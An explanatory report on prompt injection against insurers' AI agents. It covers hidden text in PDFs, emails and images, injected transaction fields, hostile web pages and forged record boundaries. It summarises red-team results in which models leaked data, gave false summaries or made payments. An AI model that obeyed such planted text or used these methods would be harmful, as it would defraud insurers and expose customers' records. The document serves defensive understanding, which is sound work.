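# Prompt injection in insurance agents: documents, callers, tool responses, and containment by limiting tools and outbound channels

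## Insurance agents, what they read and what they can do

Insurers have begun to use AI agents to take first reports of loss, read claim files, sort applications for cover and answer the telephone, work that claims handlers, underwriters and call-centre staff used to do. An AI agent here is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can call tools and read their results, not a person who sells policies. Much of what it reads comes from outside the company, often from people with a financial interest in the outcome. This exposes it to prompt injection, in which the model follows text as an instruction even though the text comes from someone without authority over the agent. What an attacker can gain depends on whose words the agent reads and which actions it can take.

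### How an agent works

An insurance agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces more text. The model cannot open a claim file or move money by itself, so ordinary software gives it a list of tools. Each tool is a function with a name, a short description and inputs for the model to fill in. For example, reading a claim requires a claim number, and sending an email requires a recipient and a message. The text the model receives at each step is its context. For a claims agent, the context contains the insurer's standing instructions, the list of tools, the current task and whatever the agent has read or heard so far on that task.

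The software runs these parts in a loop. It sends the context to the model, which produces either a final answer or a request to call a tool with particular values. If the model requests a tool, the software runs the function, adds the result (the tool response) to the end of the context, and sends the longer context back to the model. The loop continues until the model gives a final answer, the software reaches its step limit, or the case passes to a person.

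The model can access the claims database and the payment system only through requests to the software, which can refuse them. The tool response, however, enters the same context as the insurer's instructions. Once an agent has read a policyholder's description of a burst pipe, that description is part of the text that shapes its next request.

Guidewire, which sells core software to insurers, contrasts agents with traditional web applications, whose fixed inputs and outputs a developer can reason about when building them. An agent reads documents, calls tools, pulls data from several systems and writes directly to users. On Guidewire's platform, an agent acts as the user who called it, so it should see only what that user may see. The platform also denies access to tools by default and checks the values in each tool request against a schema (a fixed description of what each field may contain).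 It cuts off tool responses at about 50,000 characters, or some 8,000 words, which is still more than enough to hold an injected instruction.

Some insurance systems use a language model but are not agents. The *Use Case Catalog* (2026), a draft survey of AI applications in insurance, includes an intake system that makes five model calls, in an order fixed by the program, to extract the facts, classify the claim, rate its severity, check coverage, and recommend a team to handle it. Hostile text can corrupt a fact at the first call, and the error then carries through to the later calls, but the text cannot add a sixth call. In the catalog's claims agent, the model chooses each tool as it goes, so hostile text can affect which actions the system takes as well as what the record contains.

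### Four jobs

First notice of loss is the policyholder's first report that something has gone wrong. It reaches the insurer as a telephone call or a web form, often with photographs and supporting documents, and the policyholder supplies nearly all of it. The report becomes a claim record with a type of loss, a severity rating and an assigned team. Everyone who later works on the claim starts from that record.

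Travelers, a large American property insurer, began using a voice agent for this job in February 2026, starting with car damage claims. According to Travelers (2026), the agent gives policy information, helps customers decide whether to file, and guides them through submitting the claim. Customers can ask for a live specialist at any point. OpenAI (2026), which supplies the model, reports that the service expanded from eight states to the whole country within two months, and that 85–90% of the customers who use it complete their filing through AI. Neither company describes the agent as paying the claims it opens.

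Claim summaries come later, when the file has grown. PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work* reports that a single corporate loss can produce thousands of pages of notices, reports and letters, which a handler has to assess quickly. The insurer stores the file, but claimants, doctors, experts, repairers and opposing lawyers wrote much of it. In the *Use Case Catalog*, the agent for litigated claims has four tools, all for finding and reading documents. Its work doesn't directly trigger a payment or change of status, but a person uses the summary to decide how much money to set aside or whether to settle. Allianz describes a similar arrangement for its Insurance Copilot for motor and property claims, in which the software makes recommendations and the claims handler verifies the information and decides on coverage and payout.

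Guidewire and the catalogue disagree somewhat about how dangerous it is to have an agent summarize claims. Guidewire uses claim summaries as its example of what it calls the highest-risk pattern, an agent that reads untrusted documents. According to the catalogue, read-only tools limit a failure to the quality of the output. Guidewire ranks risk by what an agent reads and the catalogue by what it can do, and an insurer has to consider both. A summary agent may read hostile text more often than any other agent in the company and still do less harm than a payment agent that reads it once.

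An underwriting submission is the set of documents a broker sends when asking an insurer to quote for a risk. VirtusLab, a software firm that designs agents to process submissions, treats brokers as the main outside party. Its agents work from brokers' emails, PDFs and spreadsheets, and the firm assumes that any of these may contain hostile content. The broker is often only passing on what the applicant wrote. Some agents also look the applicant up on the web, where the applicant controls at least its own site. The agent then extracts the facts, compares them with the insurer's guidelines, and suggests a price.

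The American commercial insurer AIG has a tool, AIG Assist, that extracts data from broker submissions and brings the key risk information to the underwriter, according to Coverager's *AIG to roll out AIG Assist across Lexington by end of 2025*. Lexington is AIG's business for unusual and hard-to-place risks, and AIG aims for 500,000 submissions there by 2030, according to Insurance Journal's *AIG’s Zaffino* (2026). AIG's chief executive, Peter Zaffino, outlined a system of several agents on the company's results call for the first quarter of 2026, as Musselwhite (2026) reports in *AI advancing faster than expected as AIG builds multi-agentic solution*. One agent would take in the submission, one would evaluate the risk, one would compare the price with the portfolio's targets, and another would combine their findings. AIG was then testing the approach and said that human oversight would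 stay. In such a system, a broker's wording could reach the pricing agent through another agent's output, with nothing to show that an outsider wrote it.

Telephone service differs from the other jobs because the person supplying the words is present and can try again. The agent works from the caller's speech and any records it looks up during the call. Hippo, an American home insurer, states in *Hannah Handles 100% of Inbound Service Calls and Achieved 97% Customer Satisfaction* (28 May 2026) that its agent, Hannah, answers every inbound service call, authenticates the caller and passes most calls to a licensed representative. Hannah resolves 5% of calls alone. Hippo expects that share to pass 50% by early 2027, after adding coverage questions, payments and document requests.

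About 15% of Hippo's calls come from mortgage lenders checking that a borrower has cover, and Hannah has begun to take those too. Telling a caller about someone else's policy is therefore a routine part of the job. An impostor can make an ordinary request and only has to pass for someone entitled to ask.

### How much the agent may do alone

Allianz's Project Nemo, which went live in Australia in July 2025, handles claims for food that spoils during power cuts. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* follows an illustrative claim for AUD 250 through seven agents. A planner starts the work and a cyber agent monitors data security. Other agents check the policy, confirm the weather, look for fraud and calculate the payout. An audit agent then summarizes the others' decisions for an employee, who makes the payment decision. The agents' work takes less than five minutes,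 and Allianz states that payout decisions are "never automated". The safeguard is real, but the employee starts from an agent's summary.

A later Allianz page, *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, describes a narrower human role in Nemo, in which potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers. The two accounts leave it unclear whether a person still approves each payment or only each refusal, which matters because a dishonest claimant wants an approval. The page also reports that Allianz fully automated 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims in 2025, working from invoices and other documents that customers or their representatives upload, with uncertain cases going to staff.

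Lemonade, an American insurer that sells mainly through its app, gives its software more authority. According to its annual report to the US securities regulator (*Form 10-K*), as of 31 December 2025 its claims bot, AI Jim, took 96% of first notices of loss without human involvement, and the company automated about 55% of claims from start to finish. Claims that exceed the bot's authority or raise concerns go to human experts. A separate system, CX.AI, handles over half of customer inquiries without human help and can change a payment method or add a spouse to a policy.

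These are the companies' own figures, in material written for customers and investors. "Automated" can also include claims handled without a language model. Ordinary code can approve a small claim by comparing an invoice with a policy limit, and no wording in the invoice can make it skip that comparison. The shares that Lemonade and Allianz report are therefore at most an upper bound on the share of claims decided by a language model's output. They do show that insurers already pay large numbers of claims that no employee has looked at.

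### An example claim

In this invented example, a household insurer holds records on 200,000 customers and uses one agent to handle claims. The agent also answers the claims phone line, where software turns the caller's speech into text. A policyholder reports water damage from a burst pipe and sends photographs and a contractor's repair estimate of $18,400. The agent has eight tools.

| Tool | Ordinary use | What an attacker could gain from it |
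|---|---|---|
| Read a claim | Opens the claim record, its documents and its correspondence | Private details of the claim; it also brings outsiders' text into the context |
| Read any policy | Checks whether the policy covers the damage | Details of any customer's policy |
| Search customers | Finds a caller's record by name or address | Names and addresses in bulk |
| Fetch a web page | Checks that a contractor exists | A way to put text before the model, and to send data out inside the address requested |
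| Send email | Tells the policyholder the result | A way to send records to any address |
| Change payee | Pays the contractor directly when the policyholder asks | Payment to the attacker's account |
| Set claim status | Marks a claim as open, approved, denied or closed | Approval of a bad claim or closure of a good one |
| Issue payments up to $25,000 | Settles the claim | Money, with no person involved |

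In an ordinary case, the agent reads the claim and the policy, fetches the contractor's website, sets the status to approved, pays $18,400 and emails the policyholder. This takes six tool calls, and no employee sees the claim because the payment is under $25,000. The agent doesn't need to search customer records or change the payee, but it has tools for both throughout.

Four kinds of people might try to manipulate this agent. The claimant has every right to send an account of the loss and later emails, but may want a larger payment or approval of damage that the policy excludes. The contractor writes the estimate and the firm's website, and may want a higher price or a payment sent straight to its own account, possibly without the policyholder's knowledge. An impostor caller speaks to the agent directly, pretending to be the policyholder or someone else with a right to ask about the policy.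 An outsider has no part in the claim but can email the claims address or publish a page that the agent may fetch. The customer records are probably worth more to an outsider than the payout for one family's water damage.

These people can cause two harms. The first is disclosure of private records to someone who has no right to them. This requires a tool that can read the records and a way for them to leave, which may be just the agent's spoken answer to a caller. In the example, an attacker could obtain one policyholder's address or, since the search tool covers everyone, a large part of the 200,000 records.

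The second harm is an altered outcome, meaning a payment, claim status or underwriting decision that differs from what the insurer's rules would have produced. An attacker could inflate the $18,400 estimate by $6,600 and stay within the agent's $25,000 limit, or leave the amount alone and change the payee, so that all $18,400 goes to the wrong payee while the claim file looks normal. The limit applies to each payment rather than to the total, and nothing in the list of tools restricts the number of payments. Ten payments of $25,000 would come to $250,000, and the agent could still make more.

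## What prompt injection is, and what it is not

Text counts as a prompt injection only if the model follows it as an instruction and its author has no authority to give that instruction. If the agent reads an outsider's instruction, notes it in the file and carries on with its task, the attempt has failed. Authority depends on the request. The insurer may direct the agent in anything its tools allow, and a policyholder may ask for changes to their own policy. A repair contractor may send an estimate but may not tell the agent what to do with it.

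The software developer Simon Willison named the problem in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). A day earlier, Riley Goodside had shown that GPT-3, when told to translate a passage from English into French, would abandon the translation if the passage contained an instruction to write something else. This happened even after Goodside added a warning that the passage might contain such an instruction. Developers were building products that joined their own instructions and text from strangers in a single prompt. Four days after naming the problem, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he had "no idea how to reliably beat" it.

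In those early cases, the attacker typed straight into the application. This is direct injection, where the text comes from the person talking to the agent. In indirect injection, the text comes from content the agent reads while working, such as an estimate or a web page. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They found that web page text invisible to human visitors could steer Bing's chatbot when it read the page. One harm they list is that an attacker can make the model summarize someone else's document wrongly, which requires no tool beyond reading. For an insurer, that could be a claim summary that leaves out the engineer's doubts.

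Research on agents often treats the user's words as trusted. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) make this assumption in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, but add that it can be wrong. It is wrong on a public claims line, where the software's user is a caller from outside the insurer. An innocent person can also pass on an attacker's words. Greshake and colleagues mention people who paste text from a hostile website into a chatbot, and a policyholder who forwards a contractor's estimate is in much the same position. Content is untrusted if an outsider could have chosen its wording, regardless of which system stores it or who submits it.

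Prompt injection doesn't require an attacker. In *Prompt injection*, his collected posts on the subject, Willison (2025) describes a chatbot that began answering questions as a witty gerbil. It was drawing on the documentation for Willison's software, which included an example telling a model to play one.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers had met a related problem decades earlier. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that turns source code into a form a computer can run) on a commercial timesharing system. The compiler kept usage statistics in its home directory, so the operating system gave it permission to write files there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system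 let it overwrite the billing records with debugging output.

Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had its own permission and the user's, but no way to specify which one it was using for a particular file. A confused deputy is a program in this position that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The user would have had to supply a capability for the output file, and had none for the billing file.

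The claims agent in the water-damage example is such a deputy. The contractor cannot log in to the payment system, but the agent can, and the model produces its next tool call from text that includes the contractor's estimate. If words in the estimate lead it to change the payee, the payment system receives a valid request from the insurer's own agent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C concludes that designers of agents with tools should expect the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. He calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because he doubts that designers can repair it as they could a program like Hardy's compiler.

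The confused deputy is a wider idea than prompt injection. Hardy's user hid no instruction in the input, since the compiler expected a file name and the user gave it one. A caller might likewise just ask for a neighbour's policy details. The agent has permission to read every policy, so the request succeeds unless something checks whether this caller is allowed to see them.

### Jailbreaking, false evidence and persuasion

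Jailbreaking is an attempt to get past the safety rules that a developer trained into the model, for example to obtain instructions for making a weapon. According to Willison, an attack is prompt injection only if the application has joined trusted text to untrusted text. The distinction matters to anyone buying protection, because a filter trained on jailbreaks looks for harmful subjects. A request to send a payment to a new account is an ordinary sentence that claims staff write every day.

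Not everyone follows Willison's usage. According to the security firm Pillar Security, two widely used catalogues of AI attacks, OWASP's 2025 list and MITRE ATLAS, classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The techniques overlap. Some products put safety rules in their standing instructions, where an injection can override them, and a jailbreak can help an attacker get past a defence against injection. An insurer offered "prompt injection protection" should therefore ask which attacks the vendor tested.

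Unlike prompt injection, false evidence works by misleading the agent about the facts. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine a model that treats everything in a document only as a statement by its author. That model would still be misled by a doctored photograph or a made-up receipt, but it would not follow an order written in the document.

Most persuasion is not prompt injection. A claimant may argue that the policy's exclusion for slow leaks doesn't apply, or describe how badly the family needs the money, and the insurer wants the agent to weigh the argument. A model that gives it too much weight has used poor judgement, but it hasn't treated the claimant's words as instructions from the insurer.

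This boundary is not sharp. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a prompt injection attack as one in which earlier text has "unduly influenced" the model's response. Every document in a claim file is supposed to influence the response, so the definition depends on what counts as undue. The insurer's rules have to set how much influence a document should have, and that amount differs between a contractor's price and a contractor's opinion on whether to pay.

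### Four items from the water-damage claim

If the contractor's estimate contains white text on a white background telling the agent to approve the claim, and the agent approves it for that reason, this is prompt injection. David C gives nearly the same example, in which a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV that a language model will score. Hiding the text keeps human readers from seeing it, but the same instruction in black type would also be prompt injection if the agent followed it.

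Now suppose that the contractor sends an invoice for $25,000 when the work is worth $18,400. This is ordinary fraud, because the invoice contains no instruction to the agent. A model that separated instructions from data perfectly could still pay it, and the insurer would need a price check or an inspection to find the $6,600 overcharge.

A lawyer's letter is harder to classify. The water also damaged a neighbour's ceiling, and the neighbour's lawyer writes to demand settlement within 30 days. The lawyer has no authority over the agent, but the insurer still needs the agent to record the demand, note the deadline and pass the letter to a handler. An agent that does this treats the letter as information about what the lawyer wants. If the agent pays because the lawyer told it to, this is an injection under the definition, even though the lawyer was writing to the insurer and may not know that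 an agent reads the post.

The same payment could be correct. The agent might check the policy, find that it covers the neighbour's loss, and settle on day 20. Someone who sees only the letter and the payment cannot tell whether the agent followed its rules or obeyed the lawyer. Filtering commands out of incoming letters would not help, since it would remove the deadline along with the demand.

The last item is a letter in which the policyholder asks the insurer to use a new address. The policyholder has authority over this detail and the insurer wants the agent to make the change, so the agent is following a legitimate instruction, even though it arrived in a document. If a thief wrote the letter, the agent has followed an instruction from someone with no authority, which meets the definition of injection, and the letter is also false evidence of who wrote it. The wording may be identical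 in both cases, so the insurer cannot tell them apart by inspecting the text. It needs provenance, the record of who wrote a piece of data and how it reached the agent.

In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) call tasks like this context-dependent, meaning that the agent is allowed to choose its actions based on what it reads. They reviewed 78 papers on attacks and defences and found that many defences, and the benchmarks that test them, largely overlook such tasks. If a benchmark contains no requests that the agent should follow, a defence can score well by ignoring every request in a document. In an insurer's mailroom, that defence would ignore a policyholder's change-of-address request, and letters would keep going to the old address.

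Garby and colleagues offer one way to handle the address change. In their programming language for agents, data from an untrusted source stays labeled as untrusted, and a program can mark it as more trusted only through an explicit step called endorsement, which a reviewer can find and audit. An insurer's software could copy the new address from the letter, contact the policyholder through details already on file, and endorse the address only after the policyholder confirmed it. The label cannot show whether the letter is genuine, but it prevents the software from treating the address as settled before anyone has checked it.

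### Why a model cannot guarantee the separation

The argument that models cannot reliably separate instructions from data has three premises. The first is that a language model processes its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Developers add markers to show whether each part came from the system, the user or a tool, but the markers are part of the same sequence. Wang and colleagues trace prompt injection to this lack of isolation between inputs that deserve different levels of trust.

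Natural language also has no grammatical marker for instructions to the agent. "The balance goes to the contractor's new account" could be a record of the parties' agreement or an order to pay. Even an obvious command may be addressed to someone else, as the lawyer's is.

Developers train models to follow instructions, and Narisetty and colleagues point out that models do so wherever instructions appear. Developers cannot simply undo this training, because it makes the models useful. Willison says that language models are gullible and that their users need them to stay that way.

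If all three premises hold, whether the model obeys a sentence in an estimate depends on tendencies it acquired in training, and no fixed rule inside it prevents it from doing so. Narisetty and colleagues conclude only that defences inside the model can't guarantee protection. They still see a use for these defences as one layer among several.

The defence against SQL injection shows what a guarantee against prompt injection would look like. Programs use SQL to send requests to many databases. If an insurer's website searches for customers by pasting a visitor's input into an SQL command, the visitor can type further commands instead of a name, and the database will run them. A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the name, and the database fixes the command's structure separately from the value that fills the placeholder, so nothing the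 visitor types can become a command.

Narisetty and colleagues place SQL injection in a family of security flaws in which attackers pass off data as control. In their account, engineers curbed the older flaws by changing the structure of programs, after attempts to recognise hostile input had failed. In 2022, Willison hoped for a similar structural fix for prompt injection, with one slot for the developer's instructions and another for data. A GPT-3 model with separate slots already existed, but injection through the data slot still worked. By April 2023 he had concluded that making such a fix work was extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, with the current design of language models.

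David C explains that a database handles commands and values differently, while a language model only predicts the next token. Detecting attacks, training the model to prefer instructions over data, and labeling the data all try to add a distinction between the two to a technology that doesn't have one. He considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because engineers who know that problem may expect an equally complete fix. He thinks prompt injection may well never have one, though he doesn't claim that one is impossible.

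Even the fix for SQL injection would not prevent a fraudulent address change. A parameterised query ensures that the database stores the new address as data and never runs it as a command, but the database would still store a thief's address.

### Whether training can make separation good enough

An insurer might argue that it doesn't need a guarantee, since it already accepts the rare and limited losses that occur when forged letters sometimes fool its claims handlers. Handlers also receive managers' memos and claimants' letters in the same language, often in the same inbox, and tell them apart by knowing who wrote each. If training gave models a similar ability, the shared token stream would matter much less. David C agrees that training and marking can make attacks harder. Willison replies that "99% is a failing grade" in application security, because a motivated attacker will look for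 the remaining 1%.

An insurer's choice between them should depend partly on how often an attacker can try. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At 1% per attempt, a contractor who tries once, in a single estimate, would be risking the business for a 1% chance of success, which is probably not worth it. An outsider who sends 100 emails has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

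Real attempts are not independent. Some wordings will never work, however often the attacker sends them. One that does work will probably work again on the next claim, and perhaps at every insurer that uses the same model. This differs from attacks on human handlers, where a letter that fools one person may not fool the next.

A low attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) on a fixed list of known attacks is weak evidence that training has solved prompt injection. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains why by distinguishing two ways a model can resist. The model can recognise that a passage came from a tool and treat it as data whatever it contains, or it can recognise only attacks that resemble its training examples. Both produce good scores on known attacks, but only the first should carry over to new ones.

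To find out which is happening, Ye and colleagues built probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal state. They trained the probes on identical passages placed inside different markers, so the probes could learn only from the markers. They then applied the probes to a conversation in gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model whose internals are open to inspection. With the correct markers in place, the probes scored text in the style of the model's own reasoning as reasoning at 85%. The score was 83% with no markers and 85% when the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in markers labelling it as the user's words, so the style of the text had outweighed its label.

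This confusion also predicted whether attacks on agents succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes found the least confusion to 70% where they found the most. In a separate test, Ye and colleagues reworded hostile text to remove the style of the source it imitated while keeping its argument, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

These results are evidence that current training has not taught the tested models to track who is speaking, though other training might. If a model relied more on the markers than on style, that would support the insurer's objection, and the same probes could detect it. An insurer that can use its model only through a vendor's service cannot run these probes and would have to rely on the vendor or outside researchers.

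The objection would also need support from tests with adaptive attacks, in which attackers know the defence and adjust their attacks until one works. According to Willison's summary of a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, such attacks got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. The tests should show how often attacks succeed by number of attempts, and should include tasks like the address change so that a model cannot pass by refusing everything.

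The insurer would still have to decide how much failure it can accept. A 1% attack success rate might be tolerable for an agent that drafts summaries for a handler who also reads the documents. If the agent can issue any number of $25,000 payments, the same rate lets the attacker determine how much the insurer loses. David C advises that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

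## Instructions carried by documents, emails and tool responses

When a claims handler opens a contractor's estimate, they see the page as a PDF viewer displays it. The agent usually receives text that other software has extracted from the file, which may include words the viewer doesn't show. Such differences between what the handler sees and what the model receives can arise at several points after the upload.

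### From the upload to the model

A PDF consists largely of commands that place characters on a page. A text extraction program collects the characters from these commands, often without checking whether a person could see them. It may return white letters on a white background, letters too small to read, or letters hidden under a picture.

Some PDFs contain invisible text for a good reason. A scanner produces only a picture of each page, so text-recognition software adds a hidden copy of the words to make the document searchable. An insurer that rejected every file with invisible text would turn away many ordinary scanned letters. But the hidden text doesn't have to match the picture. The handler could see a price of $18,400 while the extraction program returns $25,000, or an extra paragraph addressed to the agent. Guidewire's *Securing a Claim Summarization Agent* gives the example of a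 demand letter, a claimant's formal request for payment, whose hidden text is meant to override a report that the insurer controls.

Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, traces white-on-white text to early attempts to mislead search engines and notes that it has now appeared in a US court filing.

If a file has no text layer, the software has to read the words from the image, with text recognition or a model that accepts pictures. Reading the image instead of a text layer avoids text hidden in that layer, but the image can contain inconspicuous writing of its own. The software may be able to read pale grey letters that a person could easily miss. A handler looking at a photograph of a burst pipe probably won't read a label on the shelf behind it, but the model may. Software also tends to shrink large photographs before the model receives them,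 and someone can prepare an image so that words become legible only at the smaller size. Image files also have caption and description fields, which the insurer's software may pass to the model.

An email often contains both a plain-text and an HTML version of the message, and mail programs normally display the HTML version. If the agent reads the plain text, the sender can show the handler one message and give the agent another. The HTML version can also include text styled to be invisible. Below the new message there may be weeks of quoted correspondence, which the agent reads in full but a handler scrolls past.

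The software then assembles the file for the model. A large claim file won't fit in the model's context window, so the software selects passages that seem relevant to the task or summarizes each document first. Most of the layout is lost, and a footer, a remark in the margin and a paragraph by the insurer's engineer all become plain text in one sequence. Unless the software labels each passage with its source, the model can infer where a passage came from only by its wording. The handler who reads the summary doesn't see which passages shaped it. In a file of several thousand pages, an instruction in ordinary black type on page 1,400 is about as well hidden as white text, because nobody is likely to read that far.

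### Tests on email summaries

In 2026, the security firm Forcepoint tested how fully text hidden in an email can displace the visible message. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes an Outlook add-in that joined an email's headers and body into one string and sent it to Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The model's only standing instruction was to summarize the email.

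Gibney tested an email summarizer with two emails that looked almost identical on screen. One also contained 472 characters of white text at size zero, nearly half of the 1,009 characters that the model received. The hidden text gave different facts and included an instruction not to mention the switch. Gibney chose four outcomes to check in advance, then had the model summarize each email ten times. All ten summaries of the injected email gave a false date and an invoice amount of €46,200, more than five times the real one. None gave the real deadline or the name of the person in the visible message, though every summary of the clean email had both. None of the ten false summaries indicated that the email contradicted itself.

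The test used one message and one model, and the summarizer had no defences. Gibney also set the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to zero, so the ten runs are closer to one result repeated ten times than to ten separate trials. Even if the runs had been independent, an attack that works 74% of the time would succeed in all ten about one time in 20. The injected email differed from the clean one in having both an instruction and a way of hiding it, so the test cannot show what each contributed.

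An article by the security firm ReversingLabs attributes to Gibney the claim that the attack succeeds reliably "in production conditions". His own account doesn't support this, since he calls the test system the most vulnerable way to build a summarizer. Insurers can learn from the result that an unprotected summarizer may be wrong about everything that matters without any sign of it, but the result doesn't measure how often a protected one fails.

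Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* describes tests of Microsoft Copilot in three places where office staff can ask for an email summary. Copilot refused an obvious injected instruction. When the testers put the instruction inside a longer, more natural email, the summary button in Outlook gave inconsistent results and the Outlook chat pane was mostly cautious, but Copilot in Teams added the attacker's text to the end of a normal summary. In some tests, Copilot also looked up recent internal messages and put them in a link supplied by the attacker, so a click could have sent them out. Microsoft reproduced the fault and finished patching it on 11 March 2026. An earlier attack, EchoLeak, disclosed in 2025, had also used email to get data out of Copilot.

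The same assistant was therefore safer in one interface than in another, so an insurer would have to test each one its staff use. Even if the claims agent is well defended, instructions in claimants' emails can still reach a general office assistant if handlers use it to summarize those emails.

Defenders can look for hidden text. Steve Wilson, co-chair of a generative AI security project at the non-profit security organisation OWASP, told ReversingLabs that detecting deliberately hidden text is much easier than detecting injection. Software can compare what a person would see with what the model would receive, and in Forcepoint's email it would have found a large difference. This comparison doesn't detect instructions in plain view, including any that a claimant types into a form.

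### Outsiders' words in the insurer's own database

An insurer's claims database is full of text written by other people, even if the insurer controls who logs in, backs up the data and records every change. When a policyholder reports a burst pipe through a web form, the form saves whatever they type in the loss description box. A reliable database returns that text exactly as typed, and the agent receives it in the same tool response as the insurer's own data.

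| Part of the tool response | Who chose the content |
|---|---|
| Claim number and date received | The insurer's software |
| Policy limit and exclusions | The insurer |
| Loss description | The policyholder |
| Contractor's name and invoice reference | The contractor |
| Handler's note | An employee, who may be copying from a letter |
| Earlier summary | An agent working from outsiders' text |

An insurer therefore has to decide separately how far to trust each field in a tool response. If it marks all of it as trusted because the response came from the claims system, the loss description is trusted as much as the policy limit.

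Even a short text field can carry injected instructions. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test by the security firm Blue41 of the assistant in the app of bunq, a European digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The testers sent a customer €0.02, put their instructions in the transfer's description field, and did nothing further. When the customer later asked the assistant for recent transactions, the software fetched the records, and the description entered the model's context along with the other transaction data.

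The assistant then showed the customer a request to log in again that appeared to come from the bank. Because the assistant could see the account, such a message could also mention real transactions. Blue41 produced this convincing phishing message in a controlled demonstration. No money was stolen, and a real customer would still have had to act on the request. But the request would have appeared inside the bank's own app, where people have little reason to be suspicious.

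Bunq's existing filters flagged a crude instruction in the description, but a more careful one looked much like ordinary transaction data when they examined it alone. Vissers and Van hamme discussed several remedies with the bank, including passing the model fewer fields written by outsiders, separating data from instructions, restricting links in the assistant's answers and monitoring its behaviour. They report that the measures bunq implemented resolved the vulnerability, and that the two companies checked the fix together. Bunq may have adopted only some of the options discussed, and this is a supplier's account of work for its own client.

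The test required only the access that anyone with a bank account has. An attacker could reach 10,000 customers for €200, at two cents each, if they had the account numbers and the bank didn't notice the pattern. Insurers are exposed in similar ways. A stranger can request a quote, pay a small sum towards a premium with a reference attached, or send a message through the website, and an agent may later read any of these as part of a customer's record.

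### Contractors' websites and outside tool servers

The contractor controls the website that the claims agent fetches, so the contractor can change a page after a handler has looked at it. The site can also serve one page to people and another to visitors that identify themselves as AI agents.

The consultancy CGI illustrates the risk with a hypothetical claims assistant that visits a repair firm's website while comparing estimates. The page contains a hidden instruction for AI assistants to email their notes to an outside address, and the assistant sends the adjuster's notes and customer data. The attack depends on a single agent that can fetch pages, read claim notes and email anyone, as the agent in the water-damage example can.

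*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Zscaler found live websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency. The sites placed the text off-screen or in metadata, which browsers don't display. In Zscaler's sandbox, 4 of 26 models made the payment. A page costs almost nothing to keep online, so its owner can wait for a visit from an agent that uses one of those models.

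Many agents also use tools that other companies run, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. An insurer might get storm records or repair prices this way. Even a trustworthy server can return text that an outsider wrote. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the agent, its tools and the services behind them all work as intended, and that the attacker can only supply content such as a review or an email. Attacks still succeeded in the paper's tests, because a tool that returns comments accurately will include any hostile ones.

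A dishonest or compromised tool server controls every field in its responses. It also supplies the names and descriptions of its tools, which the model reads before it begins a task, so an altered description could affect claims whose documents are all genuine. The server also receives whatever the agent sends it, such as a policyholder's address in a request for storm records. If the insurer reviewed the descriptions only when it first connected, it wouldn't notice a later change. To detect one, its software would have to keep the approved descriptions and compare them with what the server sends each time.

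### Forged senders and forged results

A tool response contains each item's content and information about who wrote it. Choi and colleagues found that an attacker who can write only the content can still forge the information about who wrote it, which they call agent data injection.

An email tool returns each message as a record with separate fields for the sender and the body, separated by punctuation such as quotation marks and brackets. The mail system fills in the sender, but the attacker writes the body. In the body, the attacker can imitate the end of one record and the start of another, naming someone the insurer trusts as the second sender. An ordinary program still reads this as one email with an odd body, but the model may read it as two emails from different people.

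In the water-damage claim, the contractor's email could contain text forged to look like a second email, in which the policyholder agrees to have the contractor paid directly. An agent that changes payees only with the policyholder's consent would accept this as consent and make the change. The agent would be following its own rules, so the forged email wouldn't need to contain any instructions.

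Choi and colleagues class this as indirect prompt injection, but it is closer to false evidence about where text came from, because the model follows no instruction from the attacker. Even a model that treated everything in a document only as its author's statement would have to know where the document ends, and this attack misleads it about that.

The researchers first tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all released in 2025, with questions such as who had written the first comment in a list. When the data was in JSON, a common format for structured records, the attack made the models return the attacker's answer in 31% to 43% of cases. Older software usually protects against this by escaping, which marks quotation marks inside a text as ordinary characters. Escaping didn't protect the models, which often read the escaped marks as field boundaries anyway.

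Forged records could work even when they imitated real ones poorly. With GPT-5.2, forgeries that used dollar signs in place of quotation marks succeeded 38.8% of the time, compared with 41.8% for those that used escaped quotation marks. The overall structure mattered more, as forgeries that didn't form a complete record worked in only 12% to 20% of cases across the six models. An attacker therefore needs a fair idea of what the insurer's records look like, which is easier to get if the insurer uses a widely sold claims system or an open-source tool.

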